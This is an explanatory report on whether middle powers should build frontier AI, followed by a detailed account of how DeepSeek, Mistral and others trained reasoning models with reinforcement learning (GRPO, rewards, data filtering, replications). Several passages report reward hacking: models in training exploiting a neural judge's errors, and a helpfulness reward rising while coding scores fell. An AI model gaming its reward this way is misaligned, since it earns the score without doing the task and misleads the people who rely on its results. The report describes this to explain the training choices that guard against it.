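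Leicht's own advice does not fit the dilemma neatly. He recommends a shared European follower as insurance against a cut-off, but the dilemma implies that such a model is either too weak or unnecessary. Insurance makes sense when nobody knows whether access will last, since a country cannot train a model after losing access. In *The Moonshot* he accepts that a follower would also weaken American bargaining power a little, give secure access where the frontier does not matter, and let firms post-train a model on confidential data. He would encourage followers through ordinary economic policy, not one large public project. The dilemma is therefore a strong argument against spending frontier-sized sums on a model that will not reach the frontier, but a weak one against a modest fallback.

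Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that countries relying on open models for most purposes may still want assured access to frontier models for a few exceptional capabilities.

A follower that publishes its weights might also provoke the US government. If it stayed four months behind, Leicht says, any dangerous American capability would be available to everyone four months later, and American companies would have only those four months to earn back their costs. A government that kept its weights private would provoke the US less, but it would not attract the users and outside developers that an open release does.

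### Milder ways to pool

Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, propose a partnership that shares Leicht's goal but not his all-or-nothing approach. Members would pool chips, researchers and data, and would bet on promising methods instead of matching American spending. They think the investment is worthwhile even if the partnership never reaches the frontier, because it would still attract talent, build infrastructure and produce good datasets. Leicht thinks such compromises defeat the project's purpose, because a project that misses the frontier does nothing about the danger that justified it.

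*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI site (not an official OECD view) about the memo, compares training a model to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries gain most by sharing the training. Each could then run the finished model on its own machines and keep its sensitive data at home.

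The memo's costs look far lower than Leicht's. It projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. These figures cover one run and one cluster, whereas Leicht counts every chip a laboratory would use over four years. The memo also says that staying competitive takes many runs and continuous research, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. For hardware, it cites Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 chips, and five planned European "gigafactories", which would have at least 100,000 each by 2027. Together they would have roughly a sixth of Leicht's 3 million chips, and the partnership would still depend on American chips.

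Two of the memo's arguments are weaker than they appear. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That count includes people who left long ago for American companies and might not return, and citations are a poor measure of the ability to run a large cluster. The memo also cites DeepSeek and Mistral as proof that clever engineering can replace spending, but acknowledges that their models were below the frontier. The two companies are therefore evidence for fast following, a strategy the memo rejects as increasingly expensive.

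Other proposals do not involve building a frontier model. Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, suggest that a small coalition co-own computing power, data and models and spend 36 months on pilots in fields such as green energy trade and biosecurity. Stanford FSI discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, which middle powers would support by buying to common standards. It expects them to have trouble acting together and thinks Washington might offer separate deals to break up the group. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, reports that Canadian foreign-policy experts have called for a charter between Canada and the EU that would include cooperation on technology. These plans need far less money than Leicht's coalition, but members would still import the best models.

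### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement between builders and importers is about how much risk a country should accept. The rest turns on matters of fact:

- Can a competent newcomer train a good reasoning model from published papers? The case for building largely assumes so, while Leicht expects a new laboratory to get vital methods by hiring people who already use them.
- How much computing power is enough? Apertus took 4,096 chips, and Leicht's frontier project would take 3 million. A useful fallback lies somewhere between an adapted open-weight model and that project.
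- How far behind are the alternatives, and is the gap growing? Abecassis and colleagues put some open models only three months behind in certain capabilities but open models in general more than six. Leicht expects the distance to increase as American laboratories use their best models to build the next ones.
- Have national programmes produced models and skills worth having? Leicht sees years of failure to get near the frontier, but a programme with a lower target could have succeeded on its own terms.
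- How quickly can a country assemble a capable team? A fallback is of little use if the people who could build it arrive after the supply has stopped.

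## What DeepSeek and Mistral published, step by step

The papers from DeepSeek and the French company Mistral cover only post-training. Each company took a model it had already built and used reinforcement learning to make it reason.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature on 17 September, and the company updated the preprint to match in January 2026. The later versions added the cost, the data counts and most of the training settings. Mistral launched its first reasoning models on 10 June 2025 (Axios, *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models*, 2025) and explained them in *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

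### DeepSeek's five stages

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning alone, and called the resulting model **R1-Zero**. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and gave it problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own markers. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and simple programs rewarded correct answers and use of the template. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because a model in training learns to exploit such a judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

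Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Some of this ability came from pre-training. DeepSeek says the pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks other than reasoning.

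**Cold-start data.** DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand worked examples. To make the examples, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several solutions to each problem and filtered for the correct and readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

**Reasoning RL.** DeepSeek repeated the R1-Zero training on this new model and added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

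In **rejection sampling**, the developer generates many answers and keeps only the good ones. DeepSeek had the model from the previous stage write several solutions to each problem, threw out the wrong and messy ones, and kept about 600,000. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, then fine-tuned on the whole set. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes this step as further training of the reasoning model. But DeepSeek's list of settings shows that the training started again from V3-Base, using the reasoning model's answers but not its weights, so a team that followed the survey would build something different.

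The **final RL stage** mixed reasoning problems with ordinary requests for 1,700 updates. Programs still scored the answers to the reasoning problems. For everything else, DeepSeek trained two reward models, one on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness and one on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used these models' scores only in the last 400 updates because longer use led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while results on programming contests fell.

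DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. IFEval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions about format, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's. All figures are percentages.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
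| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on cold-start data | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reasoning RL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus final RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 is barely better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics. The four later stages mostly made the model pleasant and dependable to use, and they account for nearly all the human labour in the recipe. A university group that wants to study reasoning could stop after the first stage, but a government that wants an assistant for its citizens would need the later stages too, with annotators and preference data in its own language.

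### What the Nature version added

The Nature version reports that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the later reinforcement learning 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data 5,000. The $294,000 excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million more according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

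The supplement to the Nature article lists the training problems by type: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, plus 66,000 general requests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check them. Programming contests often keep their official tests private, so for more than 7,000 contest problems DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate tests. DeepSeek kept the tests that correct submissions passed and that caught flaws in incorrect ones.

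These numbers don't fully describe the training data. R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per update for 10,400 updates, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That is about 208,000 different questions, far more than the 80,000 reasoning problems in the list. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than R1, but a team trying to copy the run would have to guess.

Peer reviewers also asked whether DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The company replied that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web data that already included AI-written text. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that the rebuttal was as convincing as a publication could make it. Outsiders would need the training data to check DeepSeek's claim.

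### How GRPO turns scores into learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) adjusts the model's weights in every reinforcement-learning stage. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 as an alternative to PPO, an older algorithm that needs more computing resources. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict from a half-finished answer how well the whole answer will score. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is hard when the model may backtrack thousands of tokens later. GRPO doesn't use a second network. Instead, the model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer's score with the group's average.

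Training tries to increase the quantity J:

```
J(θ) = E { (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·D_KL ) }

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
```

- θ stands for the model's weights, and E for an average over questions and the answers to them.
- q is a question, G the number of answers to it, oᵢ one of those answers and rᵢ its reward. The sign Σᵢ means adding up over all G answers.
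- π_θ(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, would write answer oᵢ. π_old is the same probability at the time the model actually wrote it.
- ρᵢ is the ratio of those two probabilities. It is 1.1 if the answer has become 10% more likely.
- Aᵢ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group.
- clip holds the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, and min takes the smaller of the two products.
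- D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, π_ref. For each answer it equals x − log x − 1, where x is π_ref(oᵢ | q) divided by π_θ(oᵢ | q). It is zero when the two models agree. β sets how heavily drift counts.

The ratio is needed because the weights change while the software is still working through a set of answers. In each round, R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers, which the software split into 16 batches, updating the weights after each batch. From the second batch onwards, the model being trained differed slightly from the one that had generated the answers.

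The clip limits how far one round can move the model. Making a good answer more likely increases J only until the ratio reaches 1+ε, and making a bad answer less likely increases J only until the ratio falls to 1−ε. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, which is extremely loose. The upper limit is then 11, and the lower limit is −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek warns that a lower ε would cut off learning from many tokens and that a higher one could make training unstable.

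Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. In Mistral's scoring, a correct answer earns 1.0 and a wrong answer in the proper format earns 0.1. The mean is (2 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.325, so the correct answers are 0.675 above it and the wrong ones 0.225 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.39, gives advantages of about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The update makes the two correct answers more likely, including any mistaken steps they contain, and the other six less likely. GRPO does not identify which steps in an answer were good, and relies on useful steps appearing more often in correct answers over many thousands of attempts.

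Rare successes count for more. With one correct answer in eight, its advantage would be +2.65. With seven correct, each would get only +0.38.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing, and the computing time used to generate eight long answers is wasted. This happens often when problems are too hard. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all 16 of DeepSeek's attempts about 85% of the time.

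This is one reason the method needs a capable base model. DeepSeek's early runs on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. Mistral later got good results from reinforcement learning alone with a 24-billion-parameter model.

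### What Mistral changed

Mistral kept GRPO but changed five parts of it, drawing on papers that other groups had published in the months after R1. Its version is:

```
J(θ) = E { (1 / total tokens in the group) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε_low, 1+ε_high)·Aᵢ ) }

counting only groups whose rewards are not all equal
```

Here t numbers the tokens in an answer, so ρᵢₜ is the ratio for a single token.

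**No drift penalty.** Mistral removed the D_KL term. It found that the model moves far from its starting point with or without the penalty, and that computing the penalty requires keeping a second copy of the model as a reference. DeepSeek had already weakened the penalty by setting β to 0.001 and replacing the reference copy every 400 updates.

**Length.** Mistral started from a version of GRPO that averages the loss over each answer separately. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Mistral instead adds up the loss on all the tokens in a group of answers and divides by the total number of tokens, which gives every token the same weight.

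**A higher upper clip.** With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before the clip stops rewarding further increases in that round. A token at 90% has no effective limit. Because the clip holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, the model can end up giving nearly the same answer every time, which produces more groups it can't learn from. Mistral raised only the upper limit and adjusted it by hand between 0.26 and 0.28 during the run to keep the answers varied. These values are not directly comparable with DeepSeek's 10, because DeepSeek's formula uses the ratio for a whole answer and Mistral's uses the ratio for one token. Researchers are still working on the clip. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (May 2026) relaxes it so that a model can learn from older answers.

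**Normalisation.** Mistral subtracts the group's mean from each reward but divides by the standard deviation across a whole minibatch, the set of answers behind one update. Dividing by the group's own standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, where rewards vary least, and can magnify trivial differences. If eight answers are all wrong and one also misses a small bonus for using the right language, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer of the eight. In Mistral's tests, however, the choice of normalisation made no significant difference.

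Before forming a batch, Mistral removes any group in which every answer earned the same reward. These groups provide no training signal, and leaving them in makes each update smaller and noisier.

### Mistral's rewards

Mistral scores each answer on four things:

| What Mistral checks | How | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One marked block of reasoning, then an answer in the required form | 0.1 if right; otherwise 0 and no further grading |
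| Correctness | A program compares the mathematical answer with the reference, or runs the code against tests | +0.9 |
| Length | A penalty that grows as the answer nears the maximum length | 0 to −0.1 |
| Language | A classifier checks that the question, reasoning and answer share one language | +0.1 |

The mathematics checker must recognise equal expressions even when they are written differently. For code, Mistral picks 20 tests at random and uses the same 20 for every answer in a group. The code must pass all of them, with a limit of four seconds and 300 megabytes of memory per test. Mistral also tried giving partial credit for passing some of the tests. This wasted only a third as many answers, but the final model scored 2% lower on a coding benchmark, perhaps because partial credit also rewards wrong solutions.

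The language reward matters most to countries that do not work in English. Without it, Mistral's early models mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The company translated a tenth of its English problems into six languages and added a small reward for answering in the user's language. The model then reasoned in that language, even when it was not one of the six. Its AIME scores were 4 to 10 percentage points lower in the six languages than in English. Mistral tested only major languages, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work in Lao or Khmer.

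As the model improved over successive stages of training, Mistral added harder problems, removed those the model always solved, and raised the length an answer could reach without penalty from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. Longer answers take up more memory, so Mistral cut the number of answers per batch from about 8,000 to 4,000 and then 2,000.

### Choosing the problems

A model learns nothing from a problem if its answers are all right or all wrong, so a developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and cut them to 501,000 by removing proofs, multi-part questions and anything else that a program could not check reliably. It then filtered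 the rest by difficulty, which left 38,000.

The difficulty filter had two rounds. First, Mistral Large 2, an ordinary model from 2024, attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped the problems the model never solved or nearly always solved. Mistral then used the remaining problems to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, only to grade the problems. This stronger model attempted the entire original set, again 16 times per problem, and Mistral removed the easiest problems and those still unsolved.

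One round of filtering would not have been enough. Mistral Large 2 was a weak grader and would have failed many problems that were hard but sound, so the filter would have removed them along with the impossible ones. A stronger model could learn most from those hard problems, and grading with the trained model kept them in the dataset. Mistral also dropped problems where most of the trained grader's attempts agreed with one another but not with the reference answer, on the assumption that the reference was wrong.

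A newcomer therefore has to carry out one reinforcement-learning run to choose the data for the next. It also has to pay for the grading, which takes about 8 million solutions (sixteen attempts at each of 501,000 problems) before the main training begins. Other developers' reasoning models can now do the grading, since R1 and many later ones are free to download. Using them makes the programme depend on a foreign model, but it is not distillation in the usual sense, because the new model never trains on their answers.

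### What the papers disclose and withhold

| | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | R1, R1-Zero and six smaller distilled models | Magistral Small only |
| Code | Basic code for running the model, not for training it | None released with the paper |
| Problem sets | Types, counts and a sample | Counts and filtering method |
| Pre-training data | General description: web pages and e-books, mostly Chinese and English | Nothing |
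| Failed attempts | Small base models, scoring individual steps, tree search | Partial credit for code, bonuses for varied answers, several updates per batch |
| Settings | Learning rate, clip, answers per question, batch size, number of updates | Batch sizes, upper clip and length limits; no learning rate, answers per question, lower clip or number of updates for the main run |
| Computing | Chips, hours and cost of the final runs | Nothing |

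DeepSeek was more open with its weights than Mistral AI. Mistral released Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, under a permissive licence, but offered the stronger Magistral Medium only through its own services, cloud providers and private contracts. An updated Medium was still not open-weight in September 2025 (Willison, 2025). Mistral has since built similar reasoning into a general model that anyone can download, according to its *Mistral Small 4*.

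Neither company released the problems it trained on. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a commentary from the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence that criticises DeepSeek's account of its data as opaque and difficult to reproduce. Both companies describe ideas they abandoned, which can save a reader months, but neither says how many runs crashed or had to start again.

The missing settings are probably the easiest of these omissions to fill in. A team can find a workable learning rate by trying several on a small model, much as Mistral tested batch sizes on a 3-billion-parameter model. The problem sets are harder to replace, since Mistral kept about one in 18 of its mathematics problems and needed a trained grader to select them. Public collections help, and Mistral itself took examples from two of them, OpenThoughts and OpenR1, to fine-tune Magistral Small.

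Neither paper explains how to pre-train a model. This matters less to a team that adapts an open-weight model, which can download the results of pre-training, than to a country that trains from scratch. Even Magistral Medium, which Mistral trained to reason "with RL alone", started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, a model that had already been through pre-training and a first round of post-training.

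## Whether other teams have reproduced the recipe

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 20 attempts to reproduce R1, about four months after DeepSeek released it. Many groups fine-tuned a small model on answers written by R1, which tests how useful those answers are for teaching but not whether anyone else can run DeepSeek's training. Others ran reinforcement learning on a base model that somebody else had pre-trained. A few companies have since run reinforcement learning on their own base models without any other developer's reasoning examples, which is closest to what a country training from scratch would have to do.

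### The first attempts

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the Open-R1 project to rebuild R1 in public. Its team gathered 220,000 mathematics problems, had R1 write two to four solutions to each, and checked most of the solutions with a program. It then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, on the 94,000 problems it considered best. According to Zhang and colleagues, the resulting model scored 36.7% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 55.5% by fine-tuning a similar Qwen model on its own 800,000 examples.

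A more informative attempt came from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Tsinghua University. In *DAPO* (2025), their researchers ran plain GRPO on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on the same base model and reached 47% on AIME 2024, but ByteDance's first run got only 30%. The researchers suspected that the R1 paper had left out details that matter at this scale. They found five changes that closed the gap, and added them one after another:

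| Change | AIME 2024 after the change (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clip | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token the same weight | 42 |
| Replace problems whose attempts are all right or all wrong | 50 |

How much each change added depends partly on the order in which the team made them. Four of the five changes reappear in some form in Mistral's recipe. The other, ignoring answers that hit the length limit, deals with a flaw in the scoring. An answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound up to that point, so the model learns to avoid good reasoning. Leaving such answers out of the update added six points.

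The final run took half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. ByteDance released the code and 17,000 problems, many rewritten so that the answer is a whole number, which a program cannot misread.

A strong team working from the published algorithm therefore began 17 points short, and found out why less than two months after R1's release. Later teams could read its explanation. But ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, and a less experienced group might not have found the faults as quickly.

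The recipe can also work without GRPO. StepFun, another Chinese company, trained Open-Reasoner-Zero on the same Qwen base with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO was meant to improve on. StepFun used 129,000 problems and rewarded only correct answers. Zhang and colleagues count Open-Reasoner-Zero among the competitive replications. The 15 reinforcement-learning projects in their overview used nine different algorithms, and only five of the projects used standard GRPO.

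### Training without a teacher

Mistral gave the first detailed account of a company doing this with a model of its own. Magistral Medium learned from reinforcement learning alone, with no reasoning traces (written-out chains of thought) from another model. *Magistral* reports that the model's scores rose from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024, from 21.2% to 64.9% on AIME 2025, and from 29.1% to 59.4% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Its final AIME 2024 score was about four points below R1-Zero's.

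Mistral's work is the best evidence that a company from a middle power can carry out the method. It is weaker evidence that such a company could do so from scratch, because Mistral began with a post-trained model and outsiders cannot tell how much model-written text that model was trained on.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, fills part of this gap. Microsoft trained the model from scratch, kept synthetic text out of pre-training and tried to remove AI-written pages from the data it collected. It then began reinforcement learning from a version that had not been trained on any reasoning traces. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects. Human evaluators preferred its answers in 49% of comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet's in 45%. In comparisons with the stronger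 Claude Opus 4.6, they preferred the Microsoft model's answers 43% of the time and Opus's 52%.

The method is recognisably DeepSeek's. Microsoft AI even started with the prompt template that DeepSeek had published for R1-Zero, and it describes two main changes to GRPO:

- Microsoft sets a target for how varied the answers should be, and the software raises or lowers the upper clip after every update, which Mistral did by hand.
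- GRPO's clip does not limit every update. If a bad answer has become much more likely since the model wrote it, the correction can be enormous and can wreck the run. Microsoft caps the probability ratio at 50 in all cases.

Microsoft changed the scale far more than the algorithm. Its model attempts each problem 128 times, compared with 16 for DeepSeek. To avoid wasting attempts, Microsoft first runs 16 and drops the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them succeed. It collected more than 5 million science and mathematics problems, including 550,000 especially hard ones, and another 160,000 programming problems. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning problems in total for R1. Microsoft took its problems from textbooks, academic papers, forums and purchased collections, and used language models to rewrite many of them and check the answers.

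A team that wanted to repeat Mistral's or Microsoft's run would first have to assemble a comparable set of problems. Olmo 3 is easier to repeat because its data and code are public. Its largest reasoning model used about as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, though on different chips, and scored much higher than Magistral Medium on AIME 2025. However, the Olmo model had learned from worked reasoning examples before reinforcement learning began, so its score does not show how well it would have done with reinforcement learning alone.

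### Which choices matter

The recipes in these papers differ in dozens of small ways, and newcomers get little guidance on which choices to copy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested many of these differences side by side in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The researchers, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, nearly three times the hours DeepSeek reported for R1, which was trained on older hardware.

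Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a public set of 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 problems held back for testing. The researchers fitted a curve to the test scores from each run:

```
R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)
```

- C is the computing used so far, and R(C) is the share of attempts at the test problems that succeed at that point.
- R₀ is the score at the start.
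- A is the ceiling, the score that the run would approach with unlimited computing.
- C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The curve separates a recipe's ceiling from how quickly the recipe approaches it, which a short experiment can confuse. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that two recipes both start at 0.20 and have B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.61 but takes 2,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 2,000 GPU-hours the first is slightly ahead, at 0.41 against 0.40. After 16,000 it has reached 0.50 and the second 0.56. A team that could run only the shorter experiment would choose the first recipe, despite its lower ceiling, unless it fitted the curve.

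Khatri and colleagues first tried each choice in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. The table gives the main results:

| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raised from 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO) instead of DAPO's | Much higher | Faster with CISPO |
| Longer answers, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
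| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger model | Much higher | Matched the small model with a sixth of the computing |
| Continuous generation while the weights update | About the same | Much faster |
| Method of normalising rewards | About the same | About the same |
| Number of attempts per problem, with the batch size fixed | About the same | About the same |

Numerical precision matters because one piece of software generates the answers and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Higher precision reduces this training-inference mismatch. When a token's probability has changed a lot, CISPO limits the weight given to that token, whereas DAPO's clipping can make training ignore it.

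The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and put the old choices back one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly every version reached a similar ceiling. DAPO's loss, which had looked clearly worse in the first round, now mainly slowed training. The precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model but still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. A good recipe can therefore work well despite one poor choice, while the weaker baseline in the first round was held back by several at once. This also explains why the study's summary lists some choices, such as dropping problems once they become easy, as affecting only speed, although the early experiments suggested that they raised the ceiling.

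ScaleRL also beat the researchers' versions of the DeepSeek, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax recipes. The researchers ran all of these in their own setup, so the comparison does not show how well each recipe works on the model it was designed for.

For a new team, the forecasts may be more useful than the ranking. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted the score at 100,000. They built ScaleRL entirely from existing methods and published the code for fitting the curves. A national laboratory could compare recipes using a few per cent of a full run's computing time and abandon the bad ones early. But the forecasts cover test problems from the same collection as the training problems, and how well they predict performance on other kinds of work remains open.

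### Dependence on the base model

Of the 15 reinforcement-learning projects that Zhang and colleagues list, 13 started from a Qwen model or from one that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's answers. All eight projects in their comparison of fine-tuning also started from Qwen. This narrow sample could make the recipe look easier than it is, because Qwen's pre-training may have supplied much of the ability that reinforcement learning brought out.

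The method also works on other base models. Mistral, Microsoft and the Chinese company Xiaomi each applied it to their own base models, and Khatri and colleagues had good results with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. But all four models come from companies with experience of large-scale pre-training, and DeepSeek's own early attempts on smaller base models failed.

A model that starts with a low score can still improve a lot. In *DAPO*, the Qwen base model began near 0% on AIME 2024 and reached 50%, since it could learn from easier problems first. Improvement depends on whether the base model sometimes solves the problems in the training set. We therefore can't tell from the near-zero AIME 2025 score of Apertus, the Swiss model, whether it would improve a great deal or hardly at all.

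### Weak tests

Nearly all of these comparisons rely on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Developers have the model attempt each problem many times and average the results, which reduces the random variation between attempts but not the error from using so few problems. For a score near 50%, that sampling error can be as high as nine points, although comparing two models on the same problems reduces it. The rise from 30% to 50% in *DAPO* is large enough to take seriously, but its three-point lead over DeepSeek amounts to about one problem.

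Models may also have seen the test problems during training. Zhang and colleagues report that problems from MATH-500, another popular test, had leaked into several public training sets, including Open-R1's. Of the projects whose fine-tuning data they examined, only two described proper checks for such leaks.

Microsoft AI removed exact and near copies of test problems from its reinforcement-learning data, and its model scored 94.5% on the AIME 2026 maths exam, only 2.5 points less than on the 2025 edition. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result. Scores this high also mean that AIME is now too easy to separate the best models.

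### From mathematics to agents

Governments have little use for a model that is good only at competition mathematics. Much of the demand is for agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It is unclear whether training on mathematics helps with that.

Reasoning skills transfer between some subjects. *Magistral* reports that a 24-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics improved from 22.7% to 38.3% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and one trained only on code improved from 32.2% to 49.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam. But reinforcement learning on mathematics and code barely changed Magistral Medium's score on Mistral's internal test of calling software functions, which went from 87.2% to 87.4%.

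Microsoft AI had to train for agentic work separately. It built practice environments from real software repositories, where the model could read and edit files, run commands and see whether the tests passed. Adding mathematics and science problems to this training made it more stable and improved results on software and tool-use tasks. Training on agent tasks did not improve the model's results in mathematics.

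Microsoft's model had uneven abilities. It came within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, but scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% on that test, and three Chinese open-weight models scored between 66% and 70%. Microsoft had not trained its model in environments designed for command-line work. A country that wants capable agents would therefore need practice environments as well as problem sets, and the 2025 papers from DeepSeek and Mistral do not explain how to build such environments.

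### Distillation, the cheaper route

A team that finds this too hard can instead fine-tune a model on a better model's answers. The projects compared below all started from 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, but some used the base model and others the instruction-following version. The scores come from *DAPO* and Zhang and colleagues.

| Project | Method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 47 |
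| DAPO | Reinforcement learning | 50 |
| s1K-1.1 | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 56.7 |
| LIMO | Fine-tuning on 817 examples | 57.1 |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning on 114,000 examples | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | Fine-tuning on about 79,000 examples | 73.0 |

LIMO used fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples and beat two large reinforcement-learning runs. The small dataset still took a lot of selection, because its developers started from tens of millions of problems, removed the easy ones, and chose the clearest solutions from human experts and several models. Light-R1 matched DeepSeek with a tenth of the examples.

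DeepSeek concluded from its own results that small models should learn from large ones. *Magistral* partly contradicts this. On Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning alone reached 65.8% on AIME 2024, while distillation from Magistral Medium reached 65.4%. Distillation did better on programming and worse on science questions. Mistral combined the two methods for Magistral Small, which reached 70.7% on AIME 2024. So a team with a good reinforcement-learning system does not need a larger model to learn from, but still benefits from having one.

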